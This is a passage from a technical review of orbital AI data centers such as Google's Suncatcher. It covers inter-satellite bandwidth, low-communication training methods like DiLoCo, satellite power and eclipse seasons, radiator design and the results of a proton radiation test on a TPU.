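Van Berkel (2026) is much more pessimistic in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. The study compares a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with a grid of 8,000 satellites, each carrying about one rack of chips. Each satellite is linked only to its nearest neighbors, with additional links joining opposite edges of the grid. With links of 100 gigabits per second, training a model with a trillion weights would be roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower in orbit. With links of 10 terabits per second, by the study's formula, a flat grid would reach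 about 6% of the speed on the ground and a three-dimensional one about 25%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each round has one million tokens, or 125 for each of 8,000 satellites. In van Berkel's formula, the speed the network allows rises in proportion to the size of the round, so Meta's 16 million tokens would bring the flat grid to about 90%. The true figure would be lower, because the usual ways of averaging gradients on such a grid send the data across its middle more than once. The formula rules out training this way over the links that satellites had until recently, but not over 10-terabit links.

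The number of chips is a firmer limit. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia processors, each about as fast as a Trillium chip. The largest cluster considered here, with 4,860 TPUs, would need about eight months to repeat that 2024 training run. A cluster with 24 chips per satellite would need 20 months. Van Berkel considers cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit "not credible" within two to three years, and optimistic even within ten.

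Google might instead run several smaller jobs at once. These could still slow each other down, since data for distant satellites has to pass through the ones in between. In *OrbitWeaver*, Luo and Zhang (2026) had a language model plan which chips should do which part of each job and whose data should go first, then improve the plan using feedback from a simulator. In simulations, this shortened the average job by 6.2% to 33.5% compared with existing planning methods.

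### Training that seldom communicates

Another way to cope with slow links is to exchange data less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted a method called federated averaging, in which many computers train copies of a model separately and combine them from time to time. The name stands for "Distributed Low-Communication". Each group of chips, or learner, starts from the same weights θ and takes H training steps on its own data, where H can be in the hundreds. Learner m then calculates how far its weights have moved:

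Δₘ = θ(start) − θₘ(after H steps)

The learners average these differences and use the result as one large gradient to update the shared weights. The update includes some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than simply averaging the weights. With eight learners, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

DiLoCo still sent all the weights at once, so it briefly needed a fast link, and the learners had to wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent a few layers at a time, with each number rounded to four bits, while training continued. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights. For 100 billion weights, they simulated only the network, and found that 1 to 5 gigabits per second would keep the chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 300 for ordinary data parallelism.

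Streaming also saves memory, which matters on a satellite. The original method needs two-thirds more memory than ordinary training. For a model with 100 billion weights, the total is 2 terabytes, slightly more than 60 Trillium chips have. The streaming version keeps most of the extra data in the host computer's memory, so the chips need only about 2% more than in ordinary training.

The newest version of DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026), adds a central program that merges whatever updates have arrived, so learners no longer wait for a slow or broken one. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights trained this way scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system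 that can carry on without its failed chips and 27% for one that cannot.

Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The comparison, which the team's paper calls "somewhat contrived", favors the new method because Google had not reserved the extra bandwidth that conventional training would normally get.

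Training over slow links has also worked outside Google. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Its results were broadly competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size. Avraham and colleagues combined infrequent averaging with pipeline parallelism and compressed the data sent between groups of layers about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights at 63% of a data center's efficiency. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) explores a mixed setup in which well-equipped participants hold a full copy of the model and weaker ones share a copy. This would suit satellites of different sizes, though the experiments stop at one billion weights.

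Four-bit rounding made almost no difference in the Decoupled DiLoCo team's tests, but two-bit rounding raised the model's error by 32%. Quality also fell slightly when the team went from 8 learners to 16. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tests changes to how learners combine their updates, with up to 128 learners. With 8 learners, the changed versions beat plain DiLoCo by more than 2%. All of these experiments used models with far fewer than a trillion weights.

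### Training across clusters

The DiLoCo training method suits a system of many clusters. Each cluster could be one learner, with fast laser links between its own satellites and slower links to other clusters. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites Google's Suncatcher paper as an example of a setting where bandwidth and reliability are both limited.

A trillion weights at four bits each make 4 terabits, and averaging them around a ring roughly doubles the traffic. If the clusters spread one exchange over 24 training steps of five seconds each, each cluster would send about 67 gigabits per second. One commercial laser terminal could carry that, so Google would not need long-range lasers on all 81 satellites in a cluster just for training, although it would want a few spares.

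Training continues while updates travel between clusters, so it can tolerate both the third of a millisecond that light takes to reach the next cluster and the much longer trip to the far side of the orbit. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) proposes replacing the exact average of all learners with approximate mixing that keeps their differences small. This could suit clusters in a ring, where each has direct links only to the clusters ahead and behind. But the clusters would still have to detect updates corrupted by radiation before passing them on.

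DiLoCo also weakens the case for flying satellites so close together. If a copy of the model fits on one satellite, satellites hundreds of kilometers apart could train it together over links of a few gigabits per second. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) reviews similar methods for ordinary constellations, whose links are intermittent, but mostly for satellites with far less computing power than Suncatcher's. Satellites need to fly close together when the model is too big for one of them. Training a model with a trillion weights takes about 12 terabytes of memory, which would require 7 satellites with 60 Trillium chips each, or 16 with 24 each. An 81-satellite cluster could therefore hold several copies.

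### Answering questions

A model that answers questions does not need gradients, so its weights take one or two bytes each instead of 12. At one byte each, a trillion weights fit on a satellite with 60 Trillium chips but not on one with 24. Van Berkel considers this kind of work promising in orbit if each satellite handles its own requests, which would not require a tight cluster.

*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) examines sharing the work among several satellites. Data centers often read the user's prompt on one set of chips and write the answer on another, because reading takes mostly computing power and writing takes mostly fast memory. The first set must then send its stored results, called the KV cache, to the second. For one large open model, the cache is 3.15 gigabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 12.62 gigabytes for one of 32,000.

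Distance hardly affects this transfer. At 800 gigabits per second, the speed of Google's bench test, the larger cache takes 0.13 seconds to send, and each additional 1,000 kilometers adds only 3.3 milliseconds. Troch and colleagues found that the transfer would account for 3.8% to 5.8% of the wait for the first word, about as much as on the ground. At 100 gigabits per second, it would account for 24% to 31% of the wait.

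Dividing the writing itself between satellites is much more sensitive to distance. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. One satellite could relate each new token to the text so far while another runs the experts, but the data would then have to make a round trip at every layer. With 94 layers and satellites 100 kilometers apart, the light's travel time alone would be 63 milliseconds per token, which would limit each user to 16 tokens per second. With satellites 200 meters apart, the travel time would be an eighth of a millisecond per token.

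Troch and colleagues allowed communication to take a tenth of the time per token. At 100 tokens per second and with 800-gigabit links, the satellites could be about 1 to 3 kilometers apart, depending on the model. Neighbors in Google's cluster are well within that limit, but satellites at opposite edges, two kilometers apart, would be too far apart for some models, including the one with 94 layers. At 1,000 tokens per second, light delay alone limits the distance between satellites running the 94-layer model to 160 meters, and neighbors in Google's cluster are farther apart than that for part of each orbit.

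The real limits would be tighter, because the calculation leaves out equipment delays. Transceivers of the type Google plans to use typically take a few microseconds to correct errors, longer than light takes to cross 200 meters. If error correction added five microseconds per trip, the added delay over 94 layers would total 0.9 milliseconds per token, nearly the whole allowance at 100 tokens per second.

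Gaalema and colleagues also see answering questions as the nearer opportunity in orbit, and reject an industry survey that recommends training instead. They calculate that 512 panels of their long satellite could serve 256 users at once, at 553 tokens per second each. They object that training needs tight synchronization, which delays between panels would disrupt. This argument is weak against Suncatcher because averaging gradients depends far more on link capacity than on delay. A better reason to start with answering questions is that a few satellites are enough for a useful service, while a large training run needs thousands of chips for months.

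Of these kinds of work, Suncatcher's design is therefore best suited to answering questions with models too large for one satellite, and next best to training medium-sized models within a cluster. Training the largest models would take many clusters and DiLoCo. But the range of models that need a cluster to answer questions may shrink as chips gain memory. An Ironwood chip has six times as much memory as a Trillium chip, so six Ironwood chips could hold a trillion one-byte weights.

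Satellites that use AI models to answer questions must also handle interruptions. Li and colleagues ran a model that interprets images and text on a satellite, and overheating interrupted it mid-task. They conclude that the software must save the model's intermediate state so the model can resume. In a cluster, the software could move that state, such as a saved KV cache, to a neighboring satellite in milliseconds.

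### The link to Earth

Google's pilot satellites use radio to reach the ground, which avoids most weather problems. Earth-imaging satellites commonly send about one gigabit per second this way. A satellite can reach a much higher total rate by using many radio beams. Converge Digest puts the downlink of SpaceX's Starlink V3 at one terabit per second, but that capacity is shared among many customers in different places.

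A laser could send more data to a single station. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite the record set by NASA's TBIRD (TeraByte Infrared Delivery), a terminal about the size of a tissue box on a small satellite. It reached 200 gigabits per second from low orbit in 2023 and once delivered 4.8 terabytes in a pass of about five minutes. Around the start of 2025, the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite reported sending 100 gigabits per second to a station on a truck from one of its imaging satellites in commercial service.

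Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend the light by varying amounts, so the beam flickers and blurs. TBIRD resent any data lost this way. A station can also correct the distortion with a mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second or more. Sending data up, which TBIRD's fast link did not do, is harder because the beam meets the turbulent air at the start of its trip, where a tiny deflection can make it miss a satellite 650 kilometers up by a large distance.

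Thick cloud blocks the beam, so Google would need ground stations in different climates. If each of five stations had clear skies 60% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be clear 99% of the time. Large files could wait for the next clear pass. A live service would need radio as a backup, or other satellites to relay its traffic.

### What goes up and what comes down

Text uses very little of this capacity. At the rate that Gaalema and colleagues calculate for their design, a 2.3-megawatt cluster would generate about 640,000 tokens per second. At four bytes each, that is 20 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections carry. Sending up prompts ten times as long as the answers would take 200 megabits per second.

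The table shows how long each kind of data would take to send over a link. It assumes unbroken contact and that the laser runs at TBIRD's speed in either direction.

| Data | Amount | Radio, 1 gigabit per second | Laser, 200 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day of text answers from one cluster | 0.2 TB | 29 minutes | 9 seconds |
| A new model with a trillion one-byte weights | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 40 seconds |
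| Text for training, 15 trillion tokens | 60 TB | 5.6 days | 40 minutes |
| Video for training, 100 million hours at 2 megabits per second | 90,000 TB | 23 years | 42 days |

The text for a large training run is as much data as nine months of the cluster's answers, but Google would have to upload it only once. It could also send the text during training, since the cluster in the earlier example would read it at only about 90 megabits per second. Video is a bigger problem, since training on it in orbit would require many laser stations. Without them, Google would have to train video models on the ground and send up only the finished weights.

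Updates can be smaller than the table suggests. SateLight, a system that Li and colleagues tested on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2, sends only the changed parts of an application, and the satellite then reassembles the application. This cut transmission time by 57% on average and by up to 91%. A retrained model would probably benefit less, because training can change nearly all its weights.

More capacity does not reduce delay. Troch and colleagues calculate a round trip of 5 to 6 milliseconds for a user directly below the dawn-dusk orbit. For a user on the equator at noon, the round trip grows to about 80 milliseconds through other low satellites and 150 through optical fiber, because light travels more slowly in glass and cables rarely take the shortest route. A relay in geostationary orbit would take about 520 milliseconds wherever the user is.

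In a chat, the delay makes an answer start later but does not slow the words that follow. It affects AI agents more, because they often call tools such as databases or code repositories and have to wait for each result before continuing. If the tools stay on Earth, 100 calls in a row add 8 to 15 seconds for the user at noon. Troch and colleagues suggest moving the most frequently used tools into orbit with the model.

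## Power from sunlight and the removal of heat

How much AI work a satellite can do depends on how much electricity its solar panels produce and how fast it can get rid of heat. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, so the satellite has to shed heat about as fast as its panels produce power.

### From sunlight to the chips

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate the power of their stand-in satellite, a Starlink V2 Mini, from the size of its solar panels, about 105 square meters. They assume that cells cover 90% of that area and turn 22% of the sunlight into electricity:

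105 m² × 1.361 kW/m² × 0.90 × 0.22 ≈ 28 kW

That comes to about 270 watts per square meter. SpaceX plans on 250 for AI1, the first satellite design for its Starmind constellation, according to Quartz (2026). At SpaceX's figure, the stand-in would produce 26 kilowatts, so Google's estimate is reasonable, though slightly high.

The rest of the sunlight mostly heats the panels, and hot cells are less efficient. Gaalema and colleagues give figures of 20% for thin silicon cells at 25°C but only 15.5% at 85°C. The panels therefore need to radiate heat from both sides, and they make poor radiators for the chips unless insulation keeps the chips' heat away from the cells.

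Only part of the 28 kilowatts reaches the chips. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that panels lose 15% of their output over a satellite's life and that the electronics that convert and distribute the power lose another 8%. It also assumes that cooling, steering, communications and other equipment need a quarter as much power as the computers. On these assumptions, the stand-in would have about 17.5 kilowatts left for computing at the end of its life. That is about 290 watts for each of 60 TPUs, including the chip's share of the host computer's power. The same 17.5 kilowatts would run only nine of Nvidia's Rubin processors, which draw 1,800 watts each.

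The panels on the cluster of 81 satellites would produce 2.3 megawatts when new, but by the end of the satellites' lives about 1.4 megawatts would be available for computing. A gigawatt of solar power from new panels would take about 440 clusters, while a gigawatt of computing at the end of the satellites' lives would take about 700.

### The eclipse season

A dawn-dusk orbit follows the Sun's average position, but the Sun moves 23.4 degrees north and south of the equator over the year. The orbit is also tilted about 8 degrees from the poles. Near one of the two solstices these angles add up, and sunlight strikes the orbital plane about 31 degrees from perpendicular. An orbit at 650 kilometers stays out of the Earth's shadow only if that angle is less than about 25 degrees, so the satellites pass through the shadow around that solstice.

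*Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* (Cooper and Nikas, 2026) calculates that a satellite at 645 kilometers has eclipses for 88 days a year, from 7 November to 3 February. The longest eclipse lasts 19.8 minutes. The dates match the published schedule of IRIS, a NASA solar observatory that flies at about that altitude. They apply if the satellite crosses the equator northward at 6 a.m. local time. If it crosses at 6 p.m., the eclipse season falls around the June solstice instead. Google's design paper does not specify which crossing time its satellites would use.

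Other analyses overlook the eclipse season. Turyshev treats a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers as practically free of eclipses. Gaalema and colleagues assume no eclipses at 1,000 kilometers, but Cooper and Nikas find 56 days of them at that altitude. SpaceX promises "continuous solar power" on *STARMIND*, its web page about the constellation, but the FCC license covers altitudes between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, all of which have an eclipse season. A fixed orbit avoids all eclipses only above about 1,400 kilometers, where radiation is stronger and launches cost more.

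At Google's altitude, the eclipses add up to about 340 hours a year, or 4% of the time. To keep a 28-kilowatt satellite running through the longest one, a battery would have to supply about 9.3 kilowatt-hours. Its mass follows from Turyshev's formula:

M = P × t / (e × D × f)

P is the power, t is the length of the eclipse, and e is the energy the battery stores per kilogram, typically 150 to 265 watt-hours in spacecraft. D is the share of the charge that operators let the satellite use, and f is the share of the original capacity left at end of life. If D and f are both 80%, the battery would weigh 55 to 97 kilograms, or 10% to 17% of the stand-in's 575 kilograms.

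This battery would keep the chips running without interruption, but it would not let them do more work. At the height of the season, the satellite spends a fifth of each orbit in shadow, so the panels have to power the chips and recharge the battery during the rest. The panels could then support a steady load of only about 22 kilowatts. The chips would get slightly more energy in total if they paused in the shadow and ran at full power in sunlight, because none would be lost in charging.

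Google could therefore let the chips pause in Earth's shadow and give each satellite only a small battery for steering, radio and memory. The 81 satellites in a cluster fly so close together that they would all enter the shadow within about a second, and the whole cluster would stop computing 14 or 15 times a day. Training could resume after each pause if the satellites kept the model's state in memory. For a service that answers questions, clusters on the sunlit part of the orbit could take over.

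According to NPR, the orbit removes the need for heavy batteries. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that orbits with a lot of sunlight also reduce the amount of hardware that wears out through repeated charging. A battery on Google's satellites would go through about 1,300 cycles a year, compared with 5,400 in an orbit that enters Earth's shadow every time around.

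### How a radiator works

Because a satellite is surrounded by a vacuum, heat can leave it only as electromagnetic radiation, mostly infrared light at these temperatures. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

A is the area and T is the temperature in kelvins, measured from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature, and it reaches about 0.9 for good radiator coatings.

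At 330 kelvins (57°C), such a coating radiates about 605 watts per square meter. A flat panel can radiate from both sides, so getting rid of 28 kilowatts would take about 23 square meters of panel.

That figure assumes the radiator absorbs nothing from its surroundings. A black radiator facing the Sun would absorb more than 1,200 watts per square meter, twice what it emits at 330 kelvins. Engineers therefore use white or mirror-like coatings, which reflect most sunlight but still emit infrared well, and turn the radiator edge-on to the Sun. A dawn-dusk orbit makes this easy because the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite.

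The Earth's heat is harder for the radiator to avoid because the Earth fills nearly a third of the sky at an altitude of 650 kilometers. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter. Depending on how the radiator is turned, each side would absorb an average of roughly 50 to 90 watts per square meter, which raises the required area from 23 square meters to between 25 and 27.

Turyshev makes larger allowances, assuming in the study's main example that other parts of the spacecraft and the surroundings reduce the radiator's output by 15% and that the radiator absorbs 150 watts per square meter. The table applies both sets of assumptions to 28 kilowatts of heat and a panel that radiates from both sides.

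| Radiator temperature | Heat emitted per square meter of each side | Panel area with nothing absorbed | Panel area with Turyshev's allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 410 W | 34 m² | 70 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 605 W | 23 m² | 38 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 770 W | 18 m² | 28 m² |
| 370 K (97°C) | 960 W | 15 m² | 21 m² |
| 400 K (127°C) | 1,310 W | 11 m² | 15 m² |

A radiator emits heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a 10% increase in temperature reduces the area needed by almost a third, before counting the heat the radiator absorbs. Absorbed heat increases the area by a larger proportion when the radiator is cool, because a cool panel emits less. At 300 kelvins, it doubles the area.

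### Why the radiators cannot simply run hotter

A radiator can never be hotter than the chips it cools, and in practice it has to be a good deal cooler, since heat flows only from hot to cold. Turyshev writes the chip's temperature as a sum:

T(chip) = T(radiator) + ΔT(package) + ΔT(cold plate) + ΔT(transport) + ΔT(panel)

Each ΔT is the temperature drop that drives heat through one part of the path: the chip's package, the metal plate against it, the pipes to the radiator, and the radiator panel.

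Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the coolant for Nvidia's Rubin processor can be no warmer than 60°C (333 kelvins) if the chip is to stay below its 105°C limit without slowing down. The radiator would have to be cooler still, so 330 kelvins is close to its upper limit, and the 350 kelvins in Turyshev's example would be too hot. A TPU that produces less heat over the same area could tolerate a warmer radiator, but Google has not published a temperature budget.

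Hot chips also waste electricity. Transistors leak more current as they warm up, and when designers change the chip to limit the leakage, they have to raise the voltage to compensate. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a Rubin-like chip uses 0.213 joules per token with coolant at 45°C and 0.274 joules at 60°C. The warmer radiator emits 20% more heat per square meter, but each token produces 29% more heat. For the same number of tokens, the satellite would need 29% more solar panel area and about 7% more radiator area. The chips would also run 14% slower.

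These estimates extrapolate from a single operating point that Nvidia has published, so the exact crossover is uncertain. They still show that the satellite with the smallest radiator per kilowatt may not be the lightest. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* adds that higher temperatures shorten the life of the chips, a serious drawback where no technician can replace them. Google plans to keep the cooling system at "nominal temperatures", which avoids these penalties but requires a larger radiator.

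### From the chip to the radiator

The heat must first pass from the chip to a metal plate. Two solid surfaces touch only at scattered high points, and in a vacuum the gaps between them conduct no heat. Engineers fill the gaps with a paste, pad or soft metal called a thermal interface material. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say Google will need advanced versions of these materials because TPUs produce a lot of heat in a small area.

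Heat pipes could carry the heat onward. A porous lining called a wick draws the condensed liquid back to the hot end, as a paper towel soaks up water, so the pipe works in weightlessness without a pump. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive parts like these because such parts are more reliable.

Heat is difficult to move over long distances. A vapor chamber, the flat version of a heat pipe, can spread heat over about a meter. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the temperature would drop by only about 5°C as one kilowatt spreads from a small computer module across a panel 1.7 meters wide. A satellite with all its chips in one place would have to move 28 kilowatts across several meters. A typical satellite heat pipe carries a few hundred watts over a meter or two, so Google might need around a hundred of them. The radiators also have to fold up for launch, and a rigid pipe cannot cross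 a hinge without a flexible section.

A pump can push liquid over longer distances and through flexible hoses. SpaceX has chosen this method for AI1, which has liquid radiators and redundant pumping loops, according to Tom's Hardware. To carry 28 kilowatts while warming by 10 degrees, water would have to flow at about 0.7 kilograms per second. A pump that is 50% efficient and works against one bar of pressure would need only about 130 watts to move it. Halving the temperature rise to keep the chips cooler would require twice the flow. This would roughly quadruple the resistance in the pipes, so the pump would need about eight times as much power.

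The University of Pennsylvania's tether design, described in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, also uses pumped water. A 2-by-3-meter radiator weighing about 5 kilograms removes 2 kilowatts of heat and keeps the electronics at about 80°C. The design relies on continuous sunlight to keep the water from freezing. At Google's altitude, the eclipse season would interrupt that sunlight, and if the chips paused too, water in thin panels could freeze within minutes. To prevent this, a satellite would need heaters, a coolant other than water, or a battery large enough to keep some of the chips running.

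Debris is another reason to favor heat pipes. A small hole can drain a whole pumped loop, but each heat pipe is sealed separately, so a hole disables only one. The chance of a puncture grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. If each satellite had a 90% chance of avoiding a leak for five years, about eight of the 81 would still leak on average. Operators can divide a loop into sections and close off a damaged one, but the valves, sensors and spare pumps add mass.

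### Satellites that shade or warm each other

In a tight cluster, one satellite could block another's sunlight or heat its radiators. Pénot and Balakrishnan found a size limit of 100 meters for satellites in Google's flat grid when sunlight hits the grid at a right angle. Near the solstice in the eclipse season, sunlight arrives 31 degrees from perpendicular, so the gaps between satellites look narrower from the Sun and the limit falls to about 85 meters. The stand-in satellite is well below that limit, at about 30 meters from tip to tip.

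Shading would be far more uneven in the three-dimensional cluster that Pénot and Balakrishnan designed. If the satellites were 100 meters across, some would keep nearly all their sunlight while others would be in almost permanent shadow. Engineers would then have to give satellites of the same design very different amounts of work.

Satellites in Google's grid would barely heat each other. A 38-square-meter radiator at 330 kelvins, squarely facing another from 100 meters away, would add less than one watt per square meter. Even if the other 80 satellites all pointed their radiators at the same one, they would add only a few watts per square meter, much less than the Earth does. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention satellites blocking each other's outgoing heat as a problem only for denser clusters, held together by forces such as magnetism.

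### Is heat the decisive obstacle?

Several reports on Suncatcher treat heat as its greatest difficulty. "Heat could become Google's biggest obstacle", according to the summary of *Google's strangest data center experiment is finally leaving Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026), and the news site The Decoder calls thermodynamics the biggest hurdle. Google also acknowledges the problem. *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) calls cooling "a crucial research challenge", as NPR reported. The first satellite can run its chips for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat.

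Data from the Chinese satellite BUPT-1 support the concern. Li and colleagues found that heat and available energy limited how much computing the satellite could do. They conclude that how long a satellite can keep up demanding work depends on its capacity to absorb and shed heat, not on the speed of its chips. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that more computing means more heat in the confined space inside a satellite. But a satellite that overheats may just have too small a radiator for its chips, and a larger radiator adds mass.

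In Turyshev's main example, each kilowatt of computing needs 12.5 kilograms of radiator and 16.9 kilograms of solar panel. Other equipment brings the total to between 34 and 59 kilograms, so the radiators make up roughly a fifth to a third of the spacecraft's mass, less than the solar panels. Turyshev concludes that orbital data centers are technically feasible but not automatically competitive with those on the ground.

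By the same figures, Google's stand-in satellite appears too light. To shed 28 kilowatts at 350 kelvins, it would need about 280 kilograms of radiator, nearly half its mass of 575 kilograms. The satellite already has some cooling for its electronics, but SpaceX did not build it to run AI chips continuously at full power. Beals told NPR that radiators are among the heaviest components of Google's first satellite, and that the team is looking for more efficient ways to cool the chips.

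SpaceX is much more optimistic about mass. It gives 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt for the whole satellite, which is less than Turyshev allows for the solar panels alone. According to SpaceX, heat "radiates freely" into space, and its satellites need only about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on the ground. The 130-watt pump estimate above makes the claim about cooling power plausible, but using less electricity does not make the radiators lighter.

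AI1's cooling is physically possible, based on its published dimensions, but the margin is small. Tom's Hardware gives up to 110 square meters of radiator for computers that draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. If both sides radiate and each absorbs 70 watts per square meter from the Earth, the average load would bring the radiators to about 58°C, just below the 60°C limit that Gaalema and colleagues estimate for the coolant of a Rubin processor. The difference of about 2°C would have to cover the temperature drop between coolant and radiator, as well as heat from the rest of the satellite. At peak load the radiators would settle at about 75°C, so with chips like Rubin, AI1 could run at its peak only in bursts.

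Tom's Hardware compares AI1 with the International Space Station, whose radiators shed roughly 70 kilowatts over 422 square meters. At its peak, AI1 would have to shed eight times as much heat per square meter. Temperature accounts for part of the difference. The station's cooling loops run only a little above freezing because they cool living quarters, and a radiator at 67°C emits more than twice as much heat. SpaceX would have to gain the rest through better design and smaller safety margins. Elon Musk has answered critics by pointing to the company's more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. These show that SpaceX can routinely cool electronics in orbit, but each handles far less heat than AI1 would.

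The laws of physics do not rule out the radiators Google needs. With Turyshev's allowances, a 28-kilowatt satellite needs 38 square meters of radiators at 330 kelvins, about a third of the area of its solar panels. If Google can unfold the panels, it can probably unfold the radiators too. It is less certain that the passive system Google prefers could carry tens of kilowatts away from densely packed chips continuously for five years. If heat pipes fell short, Google could switch to pumps, but the satellites would then depend on moving parts and on coolant that a single puncture could drain.

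## Radiation and failures that nobody can repair

Fast particles pass through every satellite, corrupting calculations and slowly damaging the chips' transistors. Some chips will also fail for the same reasons they do on Earth, but no technician can replace them in orbit.

### How radiation harms a chip

Most particles that reach a chip at 650 kilometers are protons. Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in a belt around the planet, and eruptions on the Sun add more. Cosmic rays, which come from outside the solar system, also include heavier atomic nuclei.

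Each particle knocks electrons loose. In a transistor's insulating layers, some of the positive charge left behind stays trapped. It builds up over the years until the transistor leaks current or switches at the wrong voltage. A chip's total ionizing dose is the radiation it absorbs over its life, measured in rad. One rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram.

A single particle can also cause a sudden fault, because its dense trail of free charge can turn a stored one into a zero or disturb a calculation in progress. The computer may crash, or it may continue with a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. In rare cases the charge causes a short circuit, known as latchup, that can destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

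Memory chips usually protect their contents with error-correcting codes. These codes add a few extra bits to each block of data, enough to repair one flipped bit and, typically, to detect two. Most of the circuits that do arithmetic have no such protection.

Manufacturers also sell radiation-hardened chips, but these are expensive, slower, and several generations behind. Van Berkel says that Starlink's satellites use hardened versions of two commercial chips, but rules out hardening for affordable AI in orbit. Google wants to fly the same TPUs that it uses on the ground, so it had to find out how they respond to radiation.

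### Google's proton test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put a Trillium TPU and its AMD host server in a proton beam at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis. A cyclotron accelerated the protons to an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV), at which they travel at more than a third of the speed of light. The beam was eight centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it.

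The chip ran at full power with its heat sinks attached. The main heat sink would have blocked a beam from above, so the researchers aimed the proton beam from below, through the chassis, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board. These layers slowed the protons and produced some secondary particles. Radiation-sensitive film confirmed that most of the beam reached the chip.

Google's researchers calculate that a TPU in the planned orbit would absorb about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum. The test beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so even at the lowest rate the chip received a year's dose in 75 minutes.

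The researchers ran three kinds of workload. One wrote patterns into the HBM, read them back, and logged any errors without stopping. Another kept the arithmetic units busy while using little memory, and the third ran a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The last two stopped at the first significant error, which showed how much radiation the chip had taken before it failed.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. It began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose in the planned orbit. The other workloads still ran correctly on one chip that received 15,000 rad, the dose for a century in that orbit. The researchers found no permanent failure due to dose.

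Faults from single particles were much more common. The table converts the test results into fault rates in orbit for a 3,000-TPU cluster, assuming one host server for every eight TPUs.

| Fault | Dose per fault | Faults per year in orbit | Interval in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad, about 17 on average | 9 per TPU | 20 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 per TPU | 51 minutes |
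| Crash of the TPU system | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per TPU | 4 days |
| Host crash, from its processor | 450 rad | 0.33 per host | 3 days |
| Host crash, from its memory | 400 rad | 0.38 per host | 2.6 days |

About 130 million protons have to cross each square centimeter of a single TPU to cause one silent corruption, but a gigawatt system of 440 such clusters would still have a silent corruption every three seconds.

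In Google's summary of the design, Beals calls the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard". The description fits their resistance to accumulated dose, but not their nine silent errors a year. Most of those errors came from the processor's logic and its on-chip memory. The researchers know this because they saw wrong data without an alarm from the HBM's error correction. They could not count the errors the HBM repaired itself, because its firmware reports these only above a threshold that the manufacturer sets.

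### Why errors matter more in training

Google considers this error rate "likely acceptable" for answering questions. If a chip answers one question per second, about one answer in three million would be silently corrupted, which is far rarer than a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

Large models complicate the estimate, because many chips work on each answer and serve many users at once. Suppose 60 chips serve 256 users, and each answer takes ten seconds. The group would have a silent error about every 17 hours, or once every 1.5 million answers. One in 1.5 million answers would be spoiled if the error affected only one, or one in 6,000 if it affected all 256 in progress.

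A fault can also persist. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a proton test of a much smaller AI accelerator, which sorted pictures into ten categories. After one fault, it assigned 39 pictures in a row to a category that none of the test pictures belonged to. It kept working at normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. A service in orbit would therefore need to check the answers themselves, for instance by regularly asking questions with known answers.

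During training, the chips average their gradients in every round, so a corrupted value from one chip can enter every copy of the model and affect all later rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much harm this would do and how well software could prevent it.

### How far the beam test carries over to orbit

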